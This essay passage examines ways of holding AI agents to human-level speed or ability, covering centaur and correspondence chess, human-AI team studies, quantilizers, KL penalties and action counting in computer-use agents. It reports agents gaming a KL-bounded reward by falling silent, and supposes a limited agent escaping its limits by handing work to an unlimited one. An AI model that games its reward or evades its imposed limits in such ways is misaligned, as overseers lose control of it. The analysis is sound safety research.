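| One instruction from the user, for one correction | 1,000 instructions | Individual corrections that the user requests |
| One instruction from the user, for one task | One instruction | Any amount of work within a requested task |
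| One decision by the agent, for one correction | 1,000 decisions by the agent | Any number of corrections, but no stored sequence that makes several |

Requiring an instruction for every correction would mean that human attention still limits how many the assistant can make. At five seconds per instruction, a thousand corrections would take about 83 minutes, close to the 90 minutes the first clerk needs to make them by hand. The requirement would defeat the purpose of using the assistant for routine corrections, but it could be sensible for payments or deletions.

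Requiring a decision for every correction would not slow the assistant much, since at ten decisions per second it would finish in 100 seconds. But it would have to consider each record separately, so it might notice a customer number where the letter O was correct. The rule would still have to specify how to count a script that the agent writes itself.

Jagex's rule for software that displays its website comes close to requiring an instruction for each action, because every page request must respond directly to a request from the user. An agent could open one page on command, but probably could not open fifty pages because the user asked it to find the cheapest item. Path of Exile's rule would stop an agent from starting work when a timer ran out or a complaint appeared on the screen. The rule also requires one fixed function, which would exclude an agent that chose different steps depending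 on what it found.

World of Warcraft raises the question of whether a limit applies to each agent or to each user. A user could send one instruction to ten copies of the assistant, and each copy could make one correction. Each copy would obey the rule, but the user's single instruction would produce ten corrections, which is the kind of multiplication that Blizzard banned.

Valve's test would limit the kind of work the assistant does more than the amount. Few people think clerks need to practise retyping postcodes, so the assistant could correct the whole file. If the company wanted its clerks to develop good judgement about refunds, it might reserve those decisions for them. The test suits games, exams and training, where people are supposed to exercise a skill. It gives little guidance when a company only wants its records to be correct.

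Matching a standard device would mean making the assistant use the record form with a simulated mouse, taking about a second per click. The Melee restrictions would not be enough for an agent playing the game. They add only 6 to 12 milliseconds because the buttons are still pressed by a person, who already needs about 200 milliseconds to react to even the simplest event. An agent connected to a legal box controller could respond much sooner, so its limit would also have to include the time a person needs to see what has happened and choose a response.

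## Chess played by humans with engines

A chess *engine* is a program that analyses a position and recommends a move, so it supplies the decision, whereas a macro carries out a decision the player has already made. Fast hand movements matter little in a serious game of chess, where a player may have an hour or more for about 40 moves, so nearly everything an engine adds is judgement. Players have competed with help from engines since the 1990s, and they call a human and an engine playing as one side a *centaur*.

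### Kasparov and Topalov at León

Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, and then wondered what would happen if people and computers played as partners. He describes the first trial in a 2010 essay for The New York Review of Books. In June 1998, in León, Spain, he played six games against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov, and each man had a PC running a chess program of his choice. The players used the programs to check the moves they were considering for tactical blunders, which left them free to think about strategy.

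A month before their match with computers, Kasparov beat Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without them. Hartston (1998), in *Chess*, also gives this score. With computers they drew 3–3. The Independent reported that each player won two games and drew two, and that Kasparov then won a five-minute play-off. Kasparov attributes the closer result to the computers cancelling his advantage in calculating tactics.

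The explanation is plausible, though ten games between two people are weak evidence, and Kasparov admits that neither player had much time to consult his computer. If an engine narrows the gap between two players, a limit based on a person with an engine depends less on which person is chosen as the reference and more on which engine that person uses.

The León organisers kept the format for five years. According to ChessBase's *A hand for Topalov*, Viswanathan Anand won the next three events and lost the following one to Vladimir Kramnik, and then the tournament went back to chess without computers. Some people had joked that the computers were playing with a grandmaster's help.

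### Two amateurs with three computers

In 2005 the chess site Playchess hosted a "freestyle" tournament, in which a team could include any number of people and computers. About 50 teams entered the qualifier, and titled players joined for the main event. Each side had 60 minutes per game plus 15 seconds per move.

ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005), written before the semi-finals, concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest chess player on the planet. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers. Two versions of Hydra, a chess supercomputer, had failed to reach the quarter-finals. The only quarter-finalist that ran without human help lost to a grandmaster using a weaker machine.

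The winners, however, were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire who played as ZackS. In the final they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a colleague rated above 2600 by 2.5 to 1.5. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives the amateurs' ratings as 1685 and 1398, and notes that some of the grandmasters in the event had ratings 1,000 points higher. The standard Elo formula shows how large that gap is. A player whose rating is d points below the opponent's can expect to score

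1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. At 1,000 points, that is about one point in 300 games.

Cramton and Stephen explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually chose up to three candidate moves, either from their own experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each explored different lines. When one found something promising, they examined it together and compared the evaluations of two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They had studied how each engine evaluated different kinds of position. They also tried to compensate for the *horizon effect*, which makes an engine miss events just beyond the last move it examines.

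In the deciding game of the final, they played an opening Stephen had tested in hundreds of games, with a sixteenth move he had found in a recent correspondence game. At move 23 they rejected the choice of nearly every engine because they thought a different queen move would force Dobrov to misplace his own queen.

Kasparov concluded that process can matter more than strength, because weak players who used their machines well had beaten strong players who used theirs less well. A single game separated the sides in the final, but ZackS had also finished a full point ahead of the field in both earlier stages, so luck probably does not explain the whole result. Cramton and Stephen were weak at chess without computers but very good at operating engines. Dobrov's team also had computers, so knowing which tools a person has is not enough to predict how well they will perform.

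### Whether the human still adds anything

Machines soon did better in freestyle chess. The team that won the second tournament ran Hydra and held off a German centaur in the last round, according to ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. In 2007, a 32-processor machine playing on its own came first among 112 participants in the qualifying stage of the sixth tournament, as ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports. A centaur, the Italian Eros Riccio, still won the last event of the series in 2008. But in a 2017 freestyle tournament, an engine finished first and the best centaur third.

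Engines now play at about 3600 Elo, according to Friedel (2026), in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*. By the Elo formula, a person rated 2800 would score about one point in 100 games against such an engine. That figure is rough, because people and engines rarely play each other and are rated in separate pools. Friedel, replying to a reader, passed on an expert's more generous estimate that a world champion with unlimited time could hope for one draw in ten games.

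A much weaker human partner could still help an engine by noticing its few mistakes. The economist Tyler Cowen concluded in 2013 that it was getting hard to see any major advantage in such human-engine teams, called centaurs, but Kasparov was still confident in 2017 that a centaur with the right operator could beat the best engine. In *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity*, a 2017 interview with Cowen on Conversations with Tyler, Kasparov also said that machines beat people largely because people cannot stay vigilant for long enough. This counts somewhat against his view of centaurs, because a tired person may add a mistake each time they overrule the engine.

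Correspondence chess has a longer record. Players have days for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines. The table shows the share of draws in some of its world championship finals. The figures up to the 32nd final come from CCLA, an American correspondence chess league.

| Final | Years | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 25.9% |
| 5th | 1965–1968 | 37.1% |
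| 15th | 1996–2002 | 35.8% |
| 18th | 2003–2005 | 67.6% |
| 24th | 2009–2012 | 74.3% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93.4% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 87.5% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 92.6% |
| 34th | 2024– | 100% of games finished by August 2026 |

The figures for the 32nd and 33rd finals understate how rare real wins have become. In the 32nd, one competitor lost 13 of 16 games, and 116 of the other 120 games (97%) were draws. In the 33rd, all ten wins came about because a former champion, Aleksandr Dronov, died during the event (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). The ten players who received those wins had drawn all their other games, so they shared the title.

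While the 33rd final was under way, Uri Blass wrote in the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023) that the only win might come from somebody miscopying the engine's move. Harvey Williamson replied that a player might also withdraw. According to the 2026 *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, 54% of the games in the 34th final had ended, "unfortunately all in draws!"

Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd final on a tie-break with two wins and 14 draws, did not think the best computers had decided the result. He said people had inspired the new ideas and long-term manoeuvres in his games, and computers had checked them. Yet in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, he describes correspondence chess as a canary in the coal mine. He recalls winning a 1996 invitational event with nine more wins than losses, when commercial engines were too weak to influence play much.

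Edwards could still be right about his own games despite the draws. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a serious mistake, so once engines prevent those mistakes, a player with better ideas has almost no way to turn them into wins. The ICCF results also include no group of players who merely copied an engine, for comparison. But they do show that any human contribution at the top has become too small to affect who wins.

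Organisers have tried to make results distinguish between players again by changing the scoring while still allowing engines. Nickel (2025) reports in *Not all draws are the same* that about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments end in draws, and announces a trial of a scoring system devised by Venceslav Rutar. A win is scored 5–0, a draw with unequal material 3–1, and an equal draw 2–2.

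In over-the-board chess, where players sit face to face, the International Chess Federation forbids them to consult engines or any other source of advice during a game. The stronger player still wins often enough to make the contest interesting. Chess therefore has separate competitions for people with and without engines, just as StarCraft has one game with the old selection limits and another with newer controls. An agent limited to "human" chess strength could be hundreds of rating points weaker or barely restrained, depending on whether the human in question may use an engine.

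### Experiments outside chess

Correspondence players have had years to learn when to trust an engine, much more practice than most people who take advice from an AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. They searched for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, found 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes.

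Each effect is expressed as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. A g of +0.5 means the combination scored half a standard deviation higher than whatever it was compared with.

| People with AI, compared with | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
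| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| AI alone, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People alone, where the people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

AI usually helped people, but where the AI was better than people alone, people usually made its results worse. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments that shows both effects with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

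Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the AI gave input and a person then made the final decision. Telling the person how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference.

The average effect size also varied with the type of work. It was −0.27 for choosing among fixed options and +0.19 for creating open-ended content such as text or images. The second average comes from only 34 effect sizes, and the true effect could be zero, but the difference between the two averages is statistically significant.

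The results behind these averages vary greatly between experiments, and the researchers who ran the experiments chose the tasks. Many of the studies measured only accuracy, so preventing a rare but disastrous error counted no more than preventing a minor one. The literature search ended in June 2023, so the averages are weak evidence about people using current language models.

The newer chess results, from 2025 and 2026, look quite different. Engines are far stronger than the finalists, the situation in which Vaccaro and colleagues found the largest losses, but the finalists are not losing games by overruling the engines. Expert users with plenty of time can apparently get the full benefit of a system much better than they are, whereas an inexperienced person deciding whether a hotel review is genuine often cannot.

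### How the limit becomes empty

Suppose the manager from the office example lets the assistant make decisions about refunds, but wants them to be no better than those of "a clerk with the usual tools". If the usual tools include an AI model, the limit may allow everything:

1. The permitted tools include a system at least as able as the agent.
2. The person can defer to that system without loss, meaning that by accepting its answers the person gets results as good as the system would get alone.
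3. The person with the tools is therefore at least as able as the agent.
4. A limit that holds the agent to this person's ability never binds, because the agent could not exceed it anyway.

Let A be the agent's ability, S the ability of the system among the tools, and H the ability of the person using those tools. The premises S ≥ A and H ≥ S imply that H ≥ A, so the question is whether the premises are true.

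In many cases, the person can have a system as good as the agent. Anyone can download Stockfish, the engine that posters in the forum thread assumed the finalists were using. The clerk can have a system as good as the office assistant if the assistant is a product that the clerk could use too. This is not true if the agent's developer has a stronger model that nobody else can obtain, or if the agent runs on much better hardware. An engine on a large server examines far more positions in a minute than the same engine on a laptop, so giving both sides Stockfish does not make them equal.

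Anyone could match an engine by copying its moves, apart from the occasional slip. But people in the experiments often did not accept an AI's better answers, so a limit based on their actual results would restrain the agent. In the hotel review task, an agent that was right 73% of the time would have to drop to 69%.

It is hard to see who would benefit from this limit. The agent would make four more mistakes per hundred reviews to match people who trusted their own judgement too much. A handicap like that could make sense in a game against human opponents, but not when a company wants to find fake reviews. The limit would also disappear as people learned when to defer and their score rose from 69% towards 73%, although nobody had changed the rule. In the bird task, the limit would have no effect, because people with the AI did better than the AI alone.

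So a limit based on a human with tools restrains the agent only where people make poor use of a system that is better than they are. If the limit is based on a skilled user rather than an average one, it may not restrain the agent at all.

The argument is weaker against limits on speed. A person who copies an engine's moves can match its accuracy but still needs a second or so to read and play each move, and the engine could play many moves in that time. A cap on moves per minute based on that person's pace would therefore still restrict the engine. This applies only while the system gives advice and the person makes the moves.

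### Three ways to repair the limit

The manager could freeze the toolset at a date. A chess limit dated June 2005 would hold an agent to what a team like ZackS could do with Fritz 8 and Shredder 8 on the computers of the time. This limit would restrain a modern engine, and since the old programs still exist, somebody could repeat the comparison. The date would matter a great deal, because draws rose from 35.8% of games in the correspondence final that began in 1996 to 68.6% in the one that began in 2005.

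A frozen toolset also goes out of date, and after a few years a clerk with current software might do better than the company's agent. Some tools are hard to freeze. For example, a language model that runs on its developer's servers can change or disappear. Freezing therefore suits competitions and experiments, where conditions are supposed to stay the same, better than offices.

Another option is to exclude tools that make judgements, as over-the-board chess does. Such a ban is hard to enforce on every player when people play at home. According to the ICCF's *Report of the Rules Director*, its rules committee discussed a separate division without engines, but the idea did not win a majority. A commenter on Nickel's article pointed out that only statistical programs could monitor such a ban. Setting a limit for an agent is easier, because observing a sample of people working under supervision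 is enough to find the value.

It is also hard to say which tools make judgements. ZackS used *endgame tablebases*, which store the correct result for every position with up to five pieces. Looking up a position is a form of search, like finding a customer's address, but it leaves the player nothing to decide. A reasonable test is whether a tool recommends a choice in the case at hand. This test excludes engines and tablebases but allows a database of old games that the player has to interpret. An old game that reached exactly the same position is a borderline case, like the one from which ZackS borrowed its sixteenth move.

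People keep what they have learned from engines even when they play without them. Kasparov writes that young players who train with engines grow up almost as free of dogma as the machines, and that people are starting to play more like computers. A limit based on unaided players therefore also needs to specify a date, though it will probably change more slowly than one based on players with engines.

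The remaining fix is to name the tools. The ZackS report is a good model because it lists three computers with their processors and memory, the engines with their version numbers, and the tablebases on each machine. With that much detail, anyone can check whether the list includes a system as strong as the agent. A precise list can still include the agent itself, so naming the tools makes an empty limit visible but does not prevent it. Because teams with similar tools got such different results in 2005, the rule should also specify who the people are, how long they have and how they use the tools, and someone should measure what they achieve.

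A list of named tools with version numbers already contains a date, so the manager does not have to choose between these repairs. The best combination names the tools and leaves out any that recommend the decisions the limit is meant to restrain. For refunds, the reference clerk could have the record form, a search box and the company's written policy, but no language model. For a cap on how many records the assistant changes per hour, the clerk could ask a model for advice, because advice does not make the clerk type faster.

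## Limits learned from records of human behaviour

The limits described so far are written rules, such as 22 actions per five seconds. A developer can instead record people at work and keep the agent close to what they did, without choosing a speed or listing the permitted tools. The reference human is then whoever was recorded, with whatever tools they were using.

Suppose the manager has recordings of 1,000 sessions in which clerks corrected customer records. The clerks worked by hand in 970 sessions and ran a bulk script in the other 30, and every script session corrected more records than any session done by hand. An assistant that imitated the recordings would use a script about 3% of the time. It would also copy the slow and careless sessions, so a developer usually wants an agent that does better than the average clerk but still behaves like a clerk.

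### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed one way to do this while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI safety. A *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution, which could give each action the probability that a person would take it. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the quantilizer ranks the actions by how well it expects them to serve its goal, then picks at random from the top fraction, q. It imitates people when q = 1, and settles on the best action anyone took as q approaches zero.

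Let h(a) be the probability of action a in the human records and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. Discarding everything outside the best fraction q can make the remaining actions at most 1/q times as likely:

Q(a) ≤ h(a)/q

It follows that, for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the human behaviour

A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% therefore causes at most ten times as much expected harm as people do, even if the developer never thought to measure that harm. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple. If one apple in 1,000 is rotten and the quantilizer picks from the top 2%, the chance of getting the rotten one is at most 5%.

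In the manager's example, q = 0.02 keeps the best 20 of the 1,000 sessions. All 20 used the script, so the assistant would now use it every time. Suppose each scripted session wrongly changes 100 records and the others wrongly change none. The clerks average 3 wrong changes per session, so the bound on the quantilizer's average is 3/0.02 = 150. Its actual average is 100, which is within the bound but would not reassure the manager much.

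The bound also depends on what counts as one choice. Here the assistant chooses a whole session at once. If it instead chose each of ten steps separately with q = 0.5, a particular sequence of steps could become up to 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as likely as it was among the clerks. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games, using recorded human play. In the pinball game, an agent could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table forever, which Carey treated as behaviour the designer did not want. In all three tasks, agents that only maximised the stated reward did badly on the designer's real measure, and quantilizers did better. One quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation in a hopping task,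 but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only task with a theoretical guarantee.

### KL penalties

The other method lets the agent depart from human behaviour at a price. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far the agent's probabilities, p(a), are from the human ones:

D(p‖h) = Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/h(a))

The sum runs over all actions, and ln is the natural logarithm. If v(a) is the value of action a to the agent, the agent chooses p to maximise

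Σ p(a) v(a) − λ D(p‖h)

where λ, a positive number in the same units as value, sets the price of departing from human behaviour. At the best p, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so v(a) − λ ln(p(a)/h(a)) must be equal for all actions. Solving for p gives

p(a) = h(a) × exp(v(a)/λ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula and describes it as "exponentially tilting" the original behaviour by the reward.

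Suppose working by hand always has the same value and the script is worth 5λ more. Among the clerks, the odds of a script are 3 to 97. The formula multiplies these odds by e⁵, or about 148, which gives 445 to 97, so the script's share rises from 3% to about 82%.

A quantilizer with q = 0.02 can make a script at most 50 times as likely, however good it is. A KL penalty sets no fixed limit on this multiplier, which would be about 22,000 if the script were worth 10λ more than working by hand.

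Developers of language models commonly use KL penalties. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) names ChatGPT as the most prominent example and explains that the penalty keeps such a system close to a model that only predicts text. Some researchers have also used KL penalties to build game-playing agents that cooperate well with people. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory and move at the same time, so they need to predict what their allies will do. Agents that learn only by playing against themselves develop habits that human allies do not share. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduced piKL, a planning method that penalises departures from a model trained on human games. In a version of Diplomacy without messages, piKL with one setting of λ, the penalty's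 weight, predicted human moves as well as that model did and scored 1.4 times as much.

Meta's agent Cicero also negotiates in writing. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues trained it on 125,261 online games, as described in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. Cicero predicts the other players' moves with piKL, but for its own move it picks the action with the highest v(a) + λ ln h(a). Under that rule, the manager's assistant would always use the script, because the script's extra value of 5λ exceeds the penalty of about 3.5λ for being rare.

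Staying close to human behaviour did not limit Cicero to an average human's results. Its average score over 40 games was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its human opponents. The same is true of Diplodocus, an agent that plays Diplomacy without messages. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that in a tournament with 62 people, two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among everyone who played more than two games. A KL penalty is therefore better suited to making an assistant predictable to colleagues than to limiting it to what a clerk could achieve.

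A model trained only to imitate people can be weaker than the people it copies. Jacob and colleagues estimate that a chess model trained to copy players rated 1900 to 1999 was hundreds of rating points weaker than those players, because it copied their moves without planning ahead. Adding some search made the model stronger and better at predicting the players' moves.

### When the records contain no scripts

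If none of the 1,000 sessions used a script, h(script) is zero and both methods exclude scripts completely. The quantilizer has no scripted session to pick, and the KL formula multiplies by h(script), which gives zero. Deleting the 30 scripted sessions therefore seems to be an easy way for the manager to copy an unaided clerk.

The deletion has to be nearly perfect, though. If a filter catches 27 of the 30, scripts make up only 0.3% of the remaining records, but the table shows that the assistant would still use them often.

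| Records | Scripts in the records | Quantilizer, q = 0.02 | KL penalty, script worth 5λ more | KL penalty, script worth 10λ more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 sessions | 3% | 100% | 82% | Over 99% |
| After a filter removes 27 scripted sessions | 0.3% | 15% | 31% | 99% |
| No scripts, but a model gives them a chance of 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 69% |
| No scripts, and their probability is exactly zero | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

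The third row matters because agents rarely use the raw records. Developers usually train a model on them to predict what people would do, so that the agent can handle situations nobody recorded. Cohen and colleagues argue that such a model must assign some probability to actions the people would never take, because it has too little data to rule them out. An agent that seeks reward can then exploit that small probability.

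Cohen and colleagues tested this with a language model as the imitator. The agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. It could depart from the imitator by a total of 10 or 20 *nats*, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. The agents learned to say little or nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral, which was good enough. Ten nats are enough to make an action certain when the imitator gives it a 1 in 22,026 chance, and the researchers doubt that even 1 in 22,026 real teachers would keep silent in such a conversation. Always running a script that the imitator gives a 1 in 10,000 chance would use only 9.2 nats.

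The proposed solution is an imitator that gives each action at most the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model of the humans, and asks for help when it cannot choose. Nobody can yet compute this for a large model. The manager could more simply have the record system refuse scripts. That works, but the limit is then a written rule rather than one learned from records.

Whether the penalty excludes a behaviour also depends on the order of its two distributions. D(p‖h) becomes infinite if the agent does something people never do. D(h‖p) mainly penalises the agent for neglecting what people do, and it stays finite when the agent adds something new. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) uses D(h‖p) to keep agents close to a model of human drivers while they learn over 20 billion steps of simulated driving.

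With that order, the manager's assistant would adopt scripts even if no clerk had ever used one. If a session with a script is worth 5λ more than one done by hand, and s is the share of sessions with a script, the assistant maximises 5s + ln(1 − s) by using scripts in 80% of sessions. The order probably matters less for driving, where the agent chooses small changes in position and direction that people also make. Jacob and colleagues did not find the exact form of the penalty critical in their games either, but it is critical when the purpose is to rule out a tool.

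### Who made the records, and with what

Developers now use recordings of people working in ordinary software to train *computer-use agents*, which operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. In *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) released recordings of 22,625 tasks. Students, crowd workers and employees of annotation companies made the recordings part-time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these people may not have known the most effective methods, such as keyboard shortcuts or scripts.

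The collection rules probably also excluded some tool use. Tasks were supposed to take more than 15 steps, and the team rejected any with fewer than five. A clerk who corrected a whole file by running one script could easily have taken fewer than five steps. An agent trained on these records would copy people who mostly click, partly because of how the team chose the tasks.

OpenCUA's processing also discards most human timing. It merges consecutive key presses into a single command that writes the text, and keeps only the start and end of each mouse movement. An agent can therefore copy these actions faithfully and still perform them at machine speed. A developer who wants human typing speed has to add a rate limit or keep the timing. *CUA-Suite* (Nayak, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the timing. It records experts performing about 10,000 tasks in 87 applications, with continuous video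 and a log of every click and keystroke, timed to the millisecond.

Precise timing would expose a script that edits records faster than a person can type, but not a clerk who asks a chatbot on a phone and types in the answer. The log would show ordinary human typing, although a model had made the decision. An online chess player who secretly copied an engine's moves would likewise appear in the records as a strong human player.

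AI output can also enter the data after the recording. Wang and colleagues found that training on the recorded human actions alone worked poorly, so they used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, to write the reasoning behind each step.

Keeping AI out of records of human behaviour takes deliberate effort. For *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), 25 annotators and reviewers judged the steps that agents had taken on 305 computer tasks. The project banned the annotators from using language models and checked extensively that they complied. Few workplaces would do this for their activity logs. Programmers now commonly use AI assistants, as the human participants in AppSci-Bench did, so a recent recording of someone programming probably shows a person working with an AI unless somebody prevented it.

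In April 2026, Meta began installing software that recorded how its US staff used certain work applications, according to IBTimes Australia's *Meta Installs Software to Track US Employees' Mouse Movements and Keystrokes*. A spokesperson said that models needed "real examples of how people actually use" computers. But a memo from Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, described a future in which agents do most routine work while people direct and review them. Recordings made in such an office would show people supervising agents. By June, Meta was planning to pause the programme over security concerns, according to Fadilpašić's *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees* (2026).

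A limited agent might get around its limits by handing its task to an unlimited one. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer would avoid this if such delegation looked bizarre compared with the human records. But if the records come from an office where clerks hand work to agents every day, delegation is ordinary and may well be among the most effective methods recorded. Such records would weaken one of the attractions of quantilizers.

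### Whether to learn a limit or write it

The best argument for learning a limit from records is that people cannot write down everything they expect of a colleague. Clerks may check an old letter before changing an address, or leave a disputed account alone, without any rule that tells them to. A cap on corrections per hour captures neither habit. Carey notes that, in general, a teacher may leave things out of the instructions if the demonstrations include them. Without those records, the manager would have to discover each missing rule after the assistant broke it.

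But the records do not show which habits are worth keeping and which are accidental. AlphaStar learned useless clicking from human players along with their strategies. The assistant might similarly copy a pointless step that clerks take only because the record form is badly designed.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that making an agent optimise less strongly restricts its planning and execution in general, and does not expect the gain in safety to justify the lost performance. The Diplomacy results show that performance does not have to suffer, since mild penalties improved scores there. But that improvement came partly from playing alongside people or models of them, and an assistant that corrects postcodes has no allies to coordinate with.

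A learned limit is also hard to inspect. Anyone can read a cap of 22 actions per five seconds and object to it. But to find out whether a learned limit lets the assistant use scripts, the manager would need to know how often scripts appear in the records, how much better they are than working by hand, and the value of q or λ, and even then would get only a probability.

A written ban is therefore more reliable for a tool that the manager already knows about. Learned limits are more useful for habits that nobody has listed, and a developer can combine the two. AlphaStar had both a written cap on its actions and a KL penalty during training for departing from human play, though Jacob and colleagues note that the penalty was meant to help it explore and keep its strategies varied.

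The people who make the recordings can also note which tools they used in each session. The manager could then train the assistant only on sessions done by hand, or deliberately include those that used scripts. Asking a clerk at the time is much easier than working out from keystrokes a year later whether a chatbot helped.

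## Counting actions when an agent can click, call or script

Every speed limit needs a unit to count, whether someone sets the limit by hand or derives it from records. Actions per minute was already ambiguous in StarCraft, where people act only through clicks and key presses. A software assistant in an office can also send commands directly to the record system or write a program that sends them, so the same work can count as a thousand actions or one.

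Suppose the two clerks have 300 customer records to correct. Finding and correcting one by hand takes 40 seconds, so the first clerk corrects 90 an hour and finishes in 200 minutes. The second clerk needs about ten minutes to write, test and run a script.

### Three ways to act on software

An agent can work through the screen, as a person does. It receives a picture of the screen, chooses where to click or what to type, and receives a new picture. To correct one record, it might open the record, click the field, type the new value and click Save. That makes four actions per record and 1,200 for the file.

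The agent can also use an *application programming interface* (API), a set of commands that software accepts from other programs. A single call can change one customer's postcode in the record system. Such a call can replace a series of menus, clicks and typing (*API Agents vs. GUI Agents*, 2025). Processing the file this way takes 300 calls.

The third way is to write and run a short program that goes through the file and sends 300 requests to the record system. The assistant itself makes only one call, to run the program.

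These methods also differ in what a person can see. *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (2024) notes that users can watch an agent click and type, while API calls run in the background. A manager watching the screen could see the assistant work through the record form, but would need a log to see what the script did.

Many agents can switch between methods. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes one that can click, run commands, call outside services and ask the user for confirmation. When agents have the choice, they often choose code. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that agents wrote programs even for tasks that people did in visual software. Their workflows aligned better with those of people who used programs (34.9%) than with those of people who did not (7.1%). An agent's methods therefore tend to resemble those of a person with tools, even if its speed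 limit is based on a person working alone.

### Success, steps and time

Song, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *CoAct-1*, compared clicking with code on OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs such as spreadsheets and browsers. In their system, one model plans the work and gives each part either to a model that clicks or to one that writes code. Clicking alone solved 50.68% of tasks, averaging 11.20 steps, while code alone solved 35.73%, averaging 1.14 steps. The full system solved 60.76%, averaging 10.15 steps. Because the versions solved different tasks, the step counts do not show exactly how many clicks one step of code replaces, but it could clearly replace many.

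A study of business software comes closer to the clerks' work. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, tested agents on 729 tasks in three systems, such as creating records and filtering lists. They gave the same model a web browser, a set of ready-made API tools, or a terminal in which it could write its own code. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 were:

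| What the agent used | Tasks solved | Calls per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | 79.9% | 18.0 | 114 seconds |
| Ready-made API tools | 39.2% | 4.2 | 28 seconds |
| Terminal and its own code | 78.7% | 13.0 | 77 seconds |

The ready-made tools did badly mainly because they lacked commands that the tasks required. When Bechard and colleagues replaced them with one general tool that could send any request to the API, the agent solved 79.2% of the tasks.

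The number of calls is a poor guide to how fast an agent works. With another model, GPT-5.4, the terminal agent made more calls than the browser agent (12.1 against 10.5) but finished sooner (96 seconds against 117). Bechard and colleagues point out that a script can update dozens of records in one call, while an agent with the general API tool needs a separate turn for each, but most of their tasks were small and rarely tested this.

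Bulk work does not always require code. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) tested agents on 45 phone tasks chosen to suit text commands. Agents that used commands needed about half as many steps as agents that tapped the screen, and solved more tasks in every category. Their lead was smallest in bulk operations, because an agent can still finish those by tapping repeatedly.

Comparisons with people depend on which person the researchers have in mind. For *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025), two computer science students worked out the fewest steps a person needs for each OSWorld task. The paper allows keyboard shortcuts but generally excludes scripts as beyond a typical user, except in tasks about the operating system, so its reference human is mostly unaided.

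Even for this one person, the number of steps depends on how they are counted. Spreadsheet tasks took an average of 13.2 steps when every action counted separately, and 4.5 when actions that needed no new look at the screen were grouped as one. Abhyankar and colleagues report that leading agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. That range is rough because it comes from comparing the best agent's success rate with efficiency scores that also penalise failure.

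In 2025 screen agents were also slow. One took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which Abhyankar and colleagues thought a person could do in under 30 seconds. The best agents have since become much faster. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 representative OSWorld tasks. At its lowest reasoning setting, it took an average of 90 seconds per task and scored 90.8%, compared with a human reference score of 72.4% on the benchmark.

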